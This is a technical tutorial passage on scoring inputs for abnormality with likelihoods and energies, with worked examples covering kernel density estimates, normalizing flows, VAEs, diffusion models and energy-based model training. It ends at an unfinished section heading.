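# Scoring unlabelled inputs for abnormality with likelihood and energy estimates

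## What does it mean to score an unlabelled input for abnormality?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding observations that do not fit the pattern of the rest. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, network operators to catch intrusions, and factories to catch damaged parts. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century.

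Most anomaly scoring has to work without labels. Anomalies are rare and often expensive to collect, since recording how a machine fails may mean breaking it, and they vary so much that past examples are a poor guide to new ones. Analysts therefore usually model the normal data. They take an unlabelled pool of mostly normal examples and fit a function that gives any input a single score, higher for stranger inputs. The scores rank new inputs, and a threshold determines which to accept and which to flag. The ranking can be used without the threshold. A fraud team with time to inspect fifty payments a day needs only the ranking, but a system that must block or allow each payment also needs a threshold.

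An obvious choice of score is the input's likelihood under the fitted model. The other main candidate is energy, which is closely related to likelihood.

### Three settings that papers mix

Papers on "unsupervised" or "out-of-distribution" detection can start from quite different training data. In the simplest setting, every training example is normal, because someone has checked or because the source guarantees it. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "novelty detection" only for problems with clean training data like this. Ruff and colleagues doubt that such data are common. They think people who call data "clean" usually believe that most of the examples are normal, but aren't certain about any one of them.

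A contaminated pool already contains some unnoticed anomalies. Its distribution is a mixture,

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contamination rate. The model now has to learn the normal pattern from data that partly violate it. The task often changes as well, from judging new arrivals to ranking the pool itself. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) defines it that way: given n points, of which a fraction ε below one half are outliers, find a score whose εn highest values (rounded up) fall on the outliers. The paper's comparison of methods lists older detectors, such as those based on nearest neighbours or kernel density estimates, as usable without clean data, and lists deep one-class and reconstruction networks as needing it. Names are no help here. Salehi and colleagues call the contaminated case anomaly detection, whereas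 Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call it outlier detection.

The classifier setting uses class labels but no anomaly labels. An engineer trains a network to sort images into known classes, later feeds it unlabelled inputs, and computes an abnormality score from its outputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced a popular score of this kind, minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits (the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities). The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the class labels as one of the main differences between out-of-distribution detection and anomaly detection, which typically trains on normal samples alone.

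The difference matters because a classifier can learn to separate its classes without learning what its training images look like as a whole. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that separates cats from dogs. It may label an airplane as one or the other with full confidence if the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes the two animals. Uncertainty about which known class fits best is therefore different from the chance that the input came from somewhere else. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector that measured distance in those features did only slightly better than chance.

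### Density, likelihood and energy

The density p(x) is the probability per unit of volume at the point x. It can exceed one, because only its integral over a region is a probability. It also depends on units, so lengths recorded in centimetres have densities a hundred times smaller than the same lengths recorded in metres. This change of units doesn't affect how the inputs rank, since every density shrinks by the same factor.

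The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density that a fitted model gives it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, use the word even for inputs unlike the training data, and so does most later work. For images the raw densities are too small to write down comfortably, so researchers report bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

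Here D is the number of values that make up the input, and fewer bits per dimension means a more likely input. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 256 possible levels of each value would need 8 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a neural network that computes exact likelihoods, and it averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images, or about 10,600 bits per image. A difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension is 307 bits over the whole image, which changes the density by a factor of 2³⁰⁷.

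Energy turns the scale around. A model assigns each input a number E(x), low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones, and a formula borrowed from statistical physics converts it to a density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The partition function Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Taking logarithms gives −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z, so energy and negative log-likelihood differ only by log Z. Z is an integral over every possible input, so it is the same for each x, and an input with higher energy always has lower density. Inputs can therefore be ranked without computing Z, which for images is an integral over thousands of dimensions that nobody can compute directly. A threshold that flags the 5% of normal inputs with the highest energy flags the same inputs as one that flags the 5% with the lowest density. Z is still needed to report bits per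 dimension or to tell which of two models gives the same data the higher likelihood.

### Bishop's proposal

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop used density to measure how novel an input is. Industrial users could not be sure that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs that differed from the training data were an important source of error. Bishop studied how the novelty measure related to the reliability of the network's outputs, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021), Le Lan and Dinh describe a rule that accepts an input if its density exceeds a threshold and treats everything else as an outlier. The threshold can be chosen, for instance, so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the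 training data probably included too few examples from a low-density region for the network to decide anything there.

Several researchers were exploring this idea in the early 1990s. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, paired a density model of the inputs with a classifier for fault monitoring, so that the system could handle faults missing from its training data. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussian curves to "normal" states and used it to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

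Le Lan and Dinh note that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution. With a bell curve, for example, one could reject a thin strip around the centre instead of the tails. The reason to flag low-density inputs is that the region above a density threshold is the smallest one that holds its share of the probability. If anomalies are equally likely to turn up anywhere in the space of possible inputs, accepting the smallest region lets the fewest of them through. Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known methods, including kernel density estimation, are based on this uniform assumption without stating it.

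### Anomalies, OOD inputs and two metrics

Some authors distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties, while others use the words interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues give the example of cats as the normal data, where a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. It is still useful to distinguish anomalies from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. An anomaly is any input that does not belong with the normal data, whatever its source, while an OOD input is drawn from a distribution other than the training one. Li and colleagues observe that a point can be anomalous because it lies in a sparse region of the training distribution, without any change of distribution.

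OOD benchmarks are popular partly because their results are easy to check. A researcher trains a model on CIFAR-10, tests it on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and knows which dataset each image came from. Evaluation therefore uses labels that were missing from training. Two metrics dominate these evaluations.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomaly gets a more abnormal score than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The dog test by Li and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

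FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which fits this definition only if normal inputs are the "positives". This reverses medical usage, where a positive test means that something is wrong. Yang and colleagues follow this convention, as does *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022). Other papers, including *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), count anomalies as positives, so their "FPR at 95%" is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn that these are different metrics under one name, and that some papers never state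 which they use. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the score is reversed along with the labels.

The two metrics can make the same detector look very different. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a score based on a classifier's confidence, with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC against SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, was 0.90, which seems good. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it also accepted 51% of the house numbers.

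### A worked example in one dimension

Every quantity defined above is easy to compute if normal inputs are single numbers that follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The energy is then E(x) = x²/2, and the partition function is √(2π), about 2.51.

| x | Density | Log-likelihood | Bits per dimension | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | −0.92 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.242 | −1.42 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
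| 1.96 | 0.058 | −2.84 | 4.10 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.004 | −5.42 | 7.82 | 4.50 |

All four columns put the inputs in the same order. Since 95% of the area under the curve lies between −1.96 and 1.96, flagging the 5% with the lowest density means flagging any x below −1.96 or above 1.96. Flagging any x with an energy above 1.92 is equivalent.

Suppose anomalies come from N(3,1), the same curve shifted three units to the right. The detector catches those above 1.96, which is 1.04 standard deviations below their mean, so it catches 85% of them. (The chance that an anomaly lands below −1.96 is less than one in a million.) The other 15% pass, so FPR95 is about 15%. Under the opposite convention, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. It moves to 1.36, and the reported figure is the share of normal inputs flagged, 17.5%. Setting that threshold requires knowing where the anomalies lie, which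 users in the field don't know.

AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly A gets a more abnormal score than a random normal input N. This happens when |A| > |N|, which is true exactly when A − N and A + N have the same sign. Both follow a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 2, they are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.983. The probability that they have the same sign, and so the AUROC, is 0.983² + 0.017², or about 0.97.

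The example also shows how the two terms differ. The threshold flags a normal input at 2.5 even though the process that produced it hasn't changed. A draw from N(3,1) that lands at 1 is OOD, but no density threshold of this kind will catch it.

These results depend on two assumptions. One is that the density is well estimated. Here it was known exactly, but in practice a model has to learn it from samples. If the model overestimates the standard deviation as 1.5, its threshold rises to 2.94 and it detects only 52% of the anomalies, though the ranking and the AUROC do not change. If it gets the standard deviation right but puts the centre at 1 instead of 0, the ranking also gets worse, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

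The other assumption is that abnormal inputs have low density. It held because the anomalies mostly fell where normal inputs are scarce; a cluster of anomalies close to zero would have received the highest densities and passed as normal. Better density estimates cannot fix a failure of this assumption. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) caution in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that even a perfect density estimate does not guarantee good detection.

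## How do generative models produce a likelihood to score with?

Scoring photographs or sensor readings by density requires choosing a family of densities, fitting it to the training inputs and evaluating the fitted density at each new input. Generative models, which learn a distribution well enough to produce new examples, are the usual choice, but some are unsuitable. Nalisnick and colleagues left generative adversarial networks out of their comparison because evaluating these networks' likelihood is an open problem.

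### Maximum likelihood and what it leaves open

Researchers fit most of these models by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it: they adjust the parameters θ until the density p_θ gives the training inputs the highest average log-likelihood. The justification comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model is from the data distribution p*:

KL(p* ‖ p_θ) = ∫ p*(x) log [p*(x) / p_θ(x)] dx = E[log p*(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)]

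Both averages run over inputs drawn from p*. The first doesn't depend on θ, so making the divergence small means making the second average large. Nobody knows p*, but the training inputs are samples from it, and their average estimates the one that matters:

E[log p_θ(x)] ≈ (1/N) Σ log p_θ(xₙ)

Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) note in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* that this direction of the divergence suits this situation, where one has samples from the target but can't evaluate its density.

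For anomaly detection, the important part of the integral is the weight p*(x), which is zero where normal data never fall. The model's density there adds nothing to the divergence. Training constrains the density in such regions only indirectly, because the density must integrate to one and any probability placed there is missing elsewhere. This constraint can be very weak. Moving a millionth of the probability away from the data lowers the average log-likelihood by about a millionth. If that millionth lands in an interval one billionth wide, the density there is 1,000, compared with a peak of 0.399 for the standard normal N(0,1). *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of failures on images on this difference between density and probability.

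### Kernel density estimates and Gaussian mixtures

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, usually a bell curve, on every training input and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ K_h(x − xₙ)

Here h is the bandwidth, the width of each bump. With training inputs at 0, 1 and 5 and a bandwidth of 1, the density is 0.235 at 0.5 and 0.037 at 3, so 3 gets the more abnormal score. The formula gives the estimate exactly, but scoring one input requires comparing it with all N training inputs. Choosing h to maximize the likelihood of the training inputs would shrink it to zero and leave an infinite spike on each of them, so analysts usually maximize the likelihood of held-out data instead. Choosing h gets difficult in high dimensions, because bumps wide enough to fill the gaps between examples also blur the shape of the data.

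Kernel density estimates also appear in neural density models. Engineers often add random noise to the training inputs. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the resulting distribution, for a finite training set, as an average of noise distributions centred on the training inputs. This is a kernel density estimate with the noise distribution as its kernel.

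A Gaussian mixture replaces the N bumps with a much smaller number of bell curves, each with a fitted weight wₖ, centre μₖ and covariance Σₖ:

p(x) = Σ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

The value is again exact, and the amount of computation no longer grows with the size of the training set, though it does grow with the dimension of the input. For an image with 3,072 values, one unrestricted covariance matrix has about 4.7 million separate entries, so analysts restrict the matrix's shape or compress the inputs first.

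### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model predicts each value in the input from the values before it. By the chain rule of probability the predictions multiply to give the probability of the whole, so their logarithms add:

log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose an input has three values, and a model assigns them conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.11 − 2.30 = −3.10, which corresponds to 1.49 bits per dimension. The last value accounts for about three quarters of the total. A photograph's log-likelihood has thousands of terms, so small gains on many ordinary pixels can outweigh the low probabilities of a few very surprising pixels.

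PixelCNN, an early autoregressive network for images, predicts pixels in a fixed order. The sum of the log conditionals is exact, and if the model predicts discrete pixel levels, it is the log of a probability rather than a density. Scoring is fast because every value of the input is already known, so a single pass through the network can compute all the conditionals, with masks that hide later values from each prediction. Generating a new input is slower because each value depends on the previous ones. Papamakarios and colleagues mention that early researchers dismissed the autoregressive approach as too computationally demanding because it seemed to need a separate model for each of the D dimensions. Sharing one set of parameters across all the predictions removed the need for separate models.

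### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an input x into a latent vector z of the same size, trained so that the latent vectors of normal data follow a simple distribution such as N(0,1) in each dimension. The log-likelihood comes from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first part, the latent term, measures how typical z is under the simple distribution. The second part, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. It contains the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f.

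A flow with one dimension is easy to work by hand. Let z follow N(0,1) and let x = 2z. To score x = 2, invert the function to get z = 1. The log-density of N(0,1) at 1 is −0.919 − 0.5, where −0.919 is the log of 1/√(2π) and −0.5 is −z²/2. Doubling z has spread the same probability over twice the length, which halves the density and adds log ½ = −0.693:

log p(2) = −0.919 − 0.5 − 0.693 = −2.11

The latent term is −1.419 and the volume term is −0.693, so the log-likelihood is −2.11. A direct calculation gives the same result, since x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, whose density at 2 is 0.121, and the log of 0.121 is −2.11.

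In this flow the volume term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Most flows stretch different regions by different amounts. Suppose a flow maps input A to z = 0 with slope ½, and input B to z = 2 with slope 10. A's log-likelihood is −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61, while B's is −0.92 − 2 + 2.30 = −0.62. B gets the higher likelihood even though it is further from the origin in the latent space. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms separately when they investigated failures on images.

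With many dimensions, the determinant becomes the slowest part to compute. Papamakarios and colleagues report that an unrestricted function of D values requires on the order of D³ operations, which is about 29 billion when D is 3,072. Designers therefore build flows from layers whose Jacobians are triangular, so that the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries and the number of operations grows only in proportion to D. In a coupling layer, the building block of Glow, half of the input passes through unchanged and also goes into a network that computes a scale and a shift for the other half. The layer's volume term is the sum of the log-scales, and the volume terms of stacked layers add up.

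Zhai and colleagues' TarFlow uses transformers (the architecture behind language models) to compute scales and shifts for each image patch from the patches before it. Apart from a constant, its training loss is half the squared length of the latent vector z minus the volume term. The squared length pulls latent vectors towards zero. The volume term stops the flow from collapsing everything onto a single point, because shrinking space makes this term very negative, which raises the loss.

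A flow computes an exact likelihood for continuous inputs, but pixels take discrete levels, and a continuous density could grow without limit by concentrating on those levels. The standard remedy is dequantization, which adds uniform noise as wide as one pixel level before training and scoring. The average log-density over the noise is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original discrete image. Researchers often estimate this average from one random draw, so the score changes slightly from run to run.

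The amount of noise also determines which distribution the likelihood describes. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, Zhai and colleagues got the best-looking samples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation around 0.05, compared with about 0.002 for dequantization noise. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, found that training becomes unstable when the noise is too small, because the likelihood is unbounded close to the data. A flow tuned to generate attractive images has therefore learned the density of visibly noisy images, and a clean photograph differs somewhat from the inputs it was fitted to.

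### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has a latent vector z, usually much smaller than the input. Its decoder gives a distribution p(x|z) over inputs for each z, and the likelihood averages over every z that might have produced x:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Nobody can compute this integral directly for a neural decoder. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q(z|x) over plausible latent vectors, which gives a lower bound:

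log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is high when the decoder can reproduce x from the proposed latents. The second penalizes proposals far from the prior p(z), the model's distribution over latents before conditioning on an input. Estimating the bound takes one encoder pass and one or more decoder passes.

For example, let z follow N(0,1), and let x be z plus independent noise from N(0,1). Then x has variance 2, and log p(2) is −2.27. If the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, the reconstruction term is −1.92 and the KL penalty is 0.5, so the bound is −2.42, which is 0.15 below the log-likelihood. With the correct variance of ½, the bound would equal the log-likelihood. The gap depends on how well the encoder does on each input, and since the encoder is trained only on normal data, the gap may be different for an anomaly. Ranking inputs by the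 bound can therefore give a different order from ranking them by likelihood. Drawing many latents and weighting them by importance tightens the bound but requires more decoder passes.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that adds noise to an input until only noise remains. The network estimates the gradient of the log-density at each noise level. This gradient, called the "score", is different from an abnormality score.

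Sampling usually involves fresh randomness at each step, which gives no direct way to compute a density. Researchers use the probability-flow equation instead. This is a differential equation without randomness that, if the gradients are right, has the same distribution of inputs at every noise level. It makes the model a continuous version of a normalizing flow, and as Kamkari and colleagues explain, a similar change-of-variables formula applies:

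log p₀(x) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt

In this equation, x moves with velocity v until it becomes the noise vector x_T at time T. The divergence ∇·v is the rate at which space expands around the path, and its integral is the volume term. The flow worked by hand above fits this form. Halving x gradually over one unit of time requires a velocity of −0.693x. The divergence is then −0.693 everywhere, so the integral is again −0.693.

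This likelihood is exact only in principle. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) lists errors from learning the gradient, solving the equation in finite steps and approximating the divergence. Computing the divergence exactly takes more derivative computations as the dimension grows, so most implementations estimate it using random vectors. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) explains that scoring takes far more computation than sampling because the solver needs finely spaced steps, and because either the computation needed for the divergence or the variance of its estimate grows at least in proportion to the dimension.

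The alternative is a variational bound like the VAE's, with the noisy versions of the input as the latent variables. The bound is mainly a weighted sum of the network's denoising errors across noise levels. Researchers can estimate that sum from a few random levels, which takes less computation but varies more between runs. Some detectors use the denoising errors themselves as the score.

| Model | Computed for one input | Exact? | Main cost of scoring |
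|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | Average of N bumps | Yes, for the chosen bandwidth | Comparison with every training input |
| Gaussian mixture | Weighted sum of bell curves | Yes | Large covariance matrices |
| Autoregressive | Sum of conditional log-probabilities | Yes | One pass |
| Normalizing flow | Latent term plus volume term | Yes for continuous inputs; a bound for pixels | One pass through all layers |
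| VAE | Reconstruction term minus KL penalty | Lower bound | Encoder pass plus one or more decoder passes |
| Diffusion, probability flow | Latent term plus integrated divergence | Approximate in practice | Many passes, each with a divergence estimate |
| Diffusion, variational | Weighted denoising errors | Lower bound, estimated by sampling | A few passes or many, depending on precision |

The families have overtaken one another on standard tests. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, Zhai and colleagues list 3.83 bits per dimension for PixelCNN, 3.81 for Glow, 3.52 for a deep VAE and 3.20 for the best earlier diffusion-type model. TarFlow reached 2.99, a lead over Glow of about 10,000 bits per image. But the test images are all normal, so the comparison doesn't show how these models would rank anomalies.

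### Reconstruction scores are not likelihoods

Many detectors called likelihood-based actually measure reconstruction error. An ordinary autoencoder compresses an input and rebuilds it, and the score is the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction. This score is loosely related to likelihood, because if the decoder's output is a Gaussian with fixed variance, a smaller squared error means a higher log p(x|z). But the error isn't a density over inputs. A density must integrate to one, so it can't be high everywhere, whereas a network that copies its input has zero error on everything, including anomalies.

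An autoencoder can miss anomalies even if it doesn't copy every input. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) analyses normal data that lie on several separate subspaces. For example, if normal points in three dimensions fall on either the first axis or the second, a linear autoencoder that reproduces both groups must also reproduce the whole plane through the two axes. The point (5, 5, 0) then has zero error, although it resembles neither group. A kernel density estimate with a modest bandwidth would give that point a low density. Nonlinear networks can avoid the problem, but the reconstruction loss doesn't require them to, because it constrains the model only on normal samples.

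A VAE's reconstruction probability is a third quantity. Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, trace it to An and Cho, who drew several latents for an input and averaged its likelihood under the decoder. This keeps the first part of the VAE's bound and drops the KL penalty. In the small example above, the input 2 has a log-likelihood of −2.27, a bound of −2.42 and an expected reconstruction log-probability of −1.92. Decoding the proposed mean gives 1, so the input's squared reconstruction error is 1. Dropping the penalty matters most when the decoder rebuilds an input well from a latent vector far outside the usual range, because the penalty lowers the full bound for that input but doesn't affect its reconstruction probability.

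### From training data to a score

Ebmeier and colleagues built their detector for domestic solar heating systems, where faults can go unnoticed for months. They had 39,878 days of minute-by-minute readings from 83 systems. They trained a VAE on fault-free days from 30 systems, kept nine mostly faultless systems for validation and tested on the remaining 44, so all the test data came from installations not used in training.

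Each day contains eight signals, including temperatures, flow rate and pump control. The encoder receives the day in half-hour chunks and compresses each chunk to eight latent numbers. From these the decoder produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for every signal at every minute, and each reading contributes

½ [log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²]

to the score, apart from a constant. An error of 2 contributes 7.3 if the predicted standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1.2 if it is 2. Collector temperatures swing widely on some days and barely move on others, so the same error can be alarming or routine. An ordinary spring day in one system scored −2.56. A day on which an electrical fault corrupted a temperature sensor and left the pump running scored 16.75.

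The variance made a large difference to accuracy. Ebmeier and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught and has a maximum of 1. To imitate a new installation, they gave each test system the threshold that worked best on all the others, then averaged F1 across systems. With the same training method, replacing squared error with the formula above raised this average from 0.33 to 0.46. With the best single threshold for the whole test set, the detector caught 3,060 of 4,265 faulty days and raised 597 false alarms on 21,231 normal days. Choosing that threshold required labels, but a threshold set at the 99th percentile of the validation scores did nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.76 compared with 0.78.

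The advantage over simpler methods is less certain. Principal component analysis, a linear reconstruction method, scored 0.76 with the best threshold and 0.40 on the average across systems. Engineers had also relabelled 2,170 days as faulty after inspecting days that early versions of both detectors helped select. On the original labels, the two methods averaged 0.30 and 0.28 across systems, a difference that was not statistically significant.

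Ebmeier and colleagues argue that the known failures of likelihood on images don't carry over directly, because their score is a reconstruction likelihood given the encoded input. That is correct, but their score can still miss anomalies. It misses a shutdown caused by a fault, because the shutdown looks like the ordinary dormant state and the VAE reconstructs it accurately. A large predicted variance could also hide a reconstruction error, although they saw no case of this.

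A flow can provide an actual likelihood at the same point in the pipeline. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, trained a flow to compute the density of each new observation given a window of recent ones, and used the negative log-likelihood as both the training loss and a score. On a public benchmark of time series, the method ranked seventh for single-variable series, just behind principal component analysis. On a synthetic series with altered stretches, a threshold set at the highest training score caught a change in frequency but missed two changes in amplitude, because the flow had mapped the altered readings to dense parts of its latent space. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the likelihood score works better on isolated spikes, which are common in the real series, than on changes in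 a signal's overall pattern.

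## How does an energy-based model learn its score?

The models in the previous section can compute or bound a likelihood because designers restricted their form, for example by making a flow invertible. An energy-based model has almost no such restriction. Any network that turns an input into a single number can serve as the energy function, provided the partition function Z is finite. Song and Kingma (2021) note in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that designers can therefore borrow architectures from classification, or use graph networks when the data are molecules. Training is difficult because Z changes whenever the network's parameters change, and for images nobody can compute it.

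### Three states

Suppose an input can take only three states, A, B and C, with energies 0, 1 and 3. The values of exp(−E) are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, and their sum, Z, is 1.418. Dividing each value by Z gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Z is needed only for these probabilities, since the energies alone rank C as the most abnormal state, and any energy threshold between 1 and 3 flags only C. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values at 256 levels each, the number of terms in the sum would have 7,399 digits.

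Training has to account for Z, even though scoring doesn't. If the only goal were low energy on the training inputs, a network could meet it by outputting −1,000 for every possible input. Z would grow to match, all inputs would be equally probable, and the score couldn't distinguish normal inputs from abnormal ones. Training therefore has to lower the energy of normal data relative to everything else.

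### Lowering the data and raising the samples

The log-likelihood of a training input is

log p_θ(x) = −E_θ(x) − log Z_θ

To increase it, one needs the gradient of both parts with respect to the parameters θ. The energy part is easy, since software computes it by ordinary backpropagation. For the other part, Song and Kingma differentiate under the integral sign:

∇ log Z_θ = (1/Z_θ) ∫ exp(−E_θ(x′)) (−∇E_θ(x′)) dx′ = −∫ p_θ(x′) ∇E_θ(x′) dx′

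The factor exp(−E)/Z is the model's own density, so the intractable integral has become an average over inputs drawn from the model. Putting the parts together gives

∇ log p_θ(x) = −∇E_θ(x) + average of ∇E_θ(x′) over x′ drawn from p_θ

Following this gradient lowers the energy of training inputs and raises the energy of inputs that the model generates, known as negative samples.

The three states show how this works. Let each state's energy be a separate parameter, and let the training data be half A and half B, with no C. The gradient for each energy is then the model's probability for that state minus its share of the data:

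| State | Energy | Model probability | Share of data | Change | New energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.705 | 0.5 | +0.205 | 0.205 |
| B | 1 | 0.259 | 0.5 | −0.241 | 0.759 |
| C | 3 | 0.035 | 0 | +0.035 | 3.035 |

A's energy rises even though A is normal, because the model generates it too often. The training inputs provide no information about C, so the model learns about it only from the negative samples. C's energy rises only because the model still generates it 3.5% of the time.

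### Drawing the samples

Researchers usually draw negative samples with Langevin dynamics, which moves an input step by step towards lower energy while adding noise:

x_{k+1} = x_k − (ε²/2) ∇ₓE(x_k) + ε z_k

The gradient is with respect to the input, such as an image's pixels, and z_k is fresh standard normal noise at each step. Z doesn't appear because it is the same for every x, so its gradient is zero. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a 2026 paper that still uses this sampler, explains that the noise makes the steps sample approximately instead of only descending to the lowest energy.

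With infinitely many, infinitely small steps, the chain produces true samples from the model. Real chains are short, so their samples still depend on the starting point. For example, if the model is a standard normal, whose energy is x²/2, and the step size ε is 0.4, each step multiplies the chain's average position by 0.92. After 20 steps, the average position is 0.57 for a chain that starts at 3 and 5.7 for one that starts at 30, although the true average is zero.

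Longer chains require a lot of computation. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) estimates that one Langevin step on an image takes about as much computation as one training iteration of a classifier, and every training iteration of an energy-based model needs a new set of samples. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, which differ mainly in where the chain starts.

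Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a training input and runs it for a few steps, sometimes just one. Persistent contrastive divergence starts each chain where the previous iteration's chain stopped, so the chains grow longer as training proceeds. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, keep a buffer of past samples and start 95% of their chains from it and the rest from uniform noise.

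Grathwohl and colleagues used the same kind of buffer, with 10,000 samples and 20 steps per iteration. When they instead started every chain from noise, they needed at least 80 steps for stable training. Their step size corresponds to ε² = 2, for which the theory requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, but they used 0.01. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler, though it works in practice.

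One problem with their models trained on CIFAR-10 was that samples from recently restarted chains almost always looked like frogs, while those from old chains almost always looked like cars. Training also diverged occasionally, when the buffer supplied a sample with such high energy that its gradient swamped all the others. When it did, they restarted from a saved checkpoint and lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of steps. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributes this instability to poor negative samples, which unbalance the contributions of data and samples to the gradient, and proposes a training procedure that restores the balance.

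### Regions the sampler never visits

For anomaly detection, the most serious sampling failure is a region that no chain reaches. If C in the three-state example starts with an energy of −1, the model gives it a probability of 0.67, and the exact gradient would raise its energy quickly. But if the chains start at training inputs and are too short to get from A or B to C, the sampler never generates C. C's energy then stays at −1 while A and B settle at 0.5 each, where the samples match the data perfectly. The detector now ranks C, which never occurs in the data, as the most normal of the three.

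Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, deliberately produced this failure by using contrastive divergence to train an energy-based model on points from eight clusters in the plane. The negative samples stayed close to the clusters, and a false region of high density remained in the empty middle. Persistent chains also did badly. Without restarts, they became correlated and covered only some of the clusters at any time, so the density oscillated. With occasional restarts from noise, the samples looked good but the density was still wrong. Yoon and colleagues connect this result to earlier work by Nijkamp and others, who found that training with short chains from noise trains a network to turn noise into realistic samples without making its energy a model of the density.

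Good-looking samples are weak evidence of a good detector, because they come only from regions the chain reaches, and an anomaly can fall outside those regions.

Even a perfect sampler might not solve the problem if the region has a high density but holds very little probability, as in Kamkari and colleagues' account of flows and diffusion models. If the region holds a millionth of the probability, the sampler lands there about once in a million draws, so training does little to correct the energy there.

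### Training without samples

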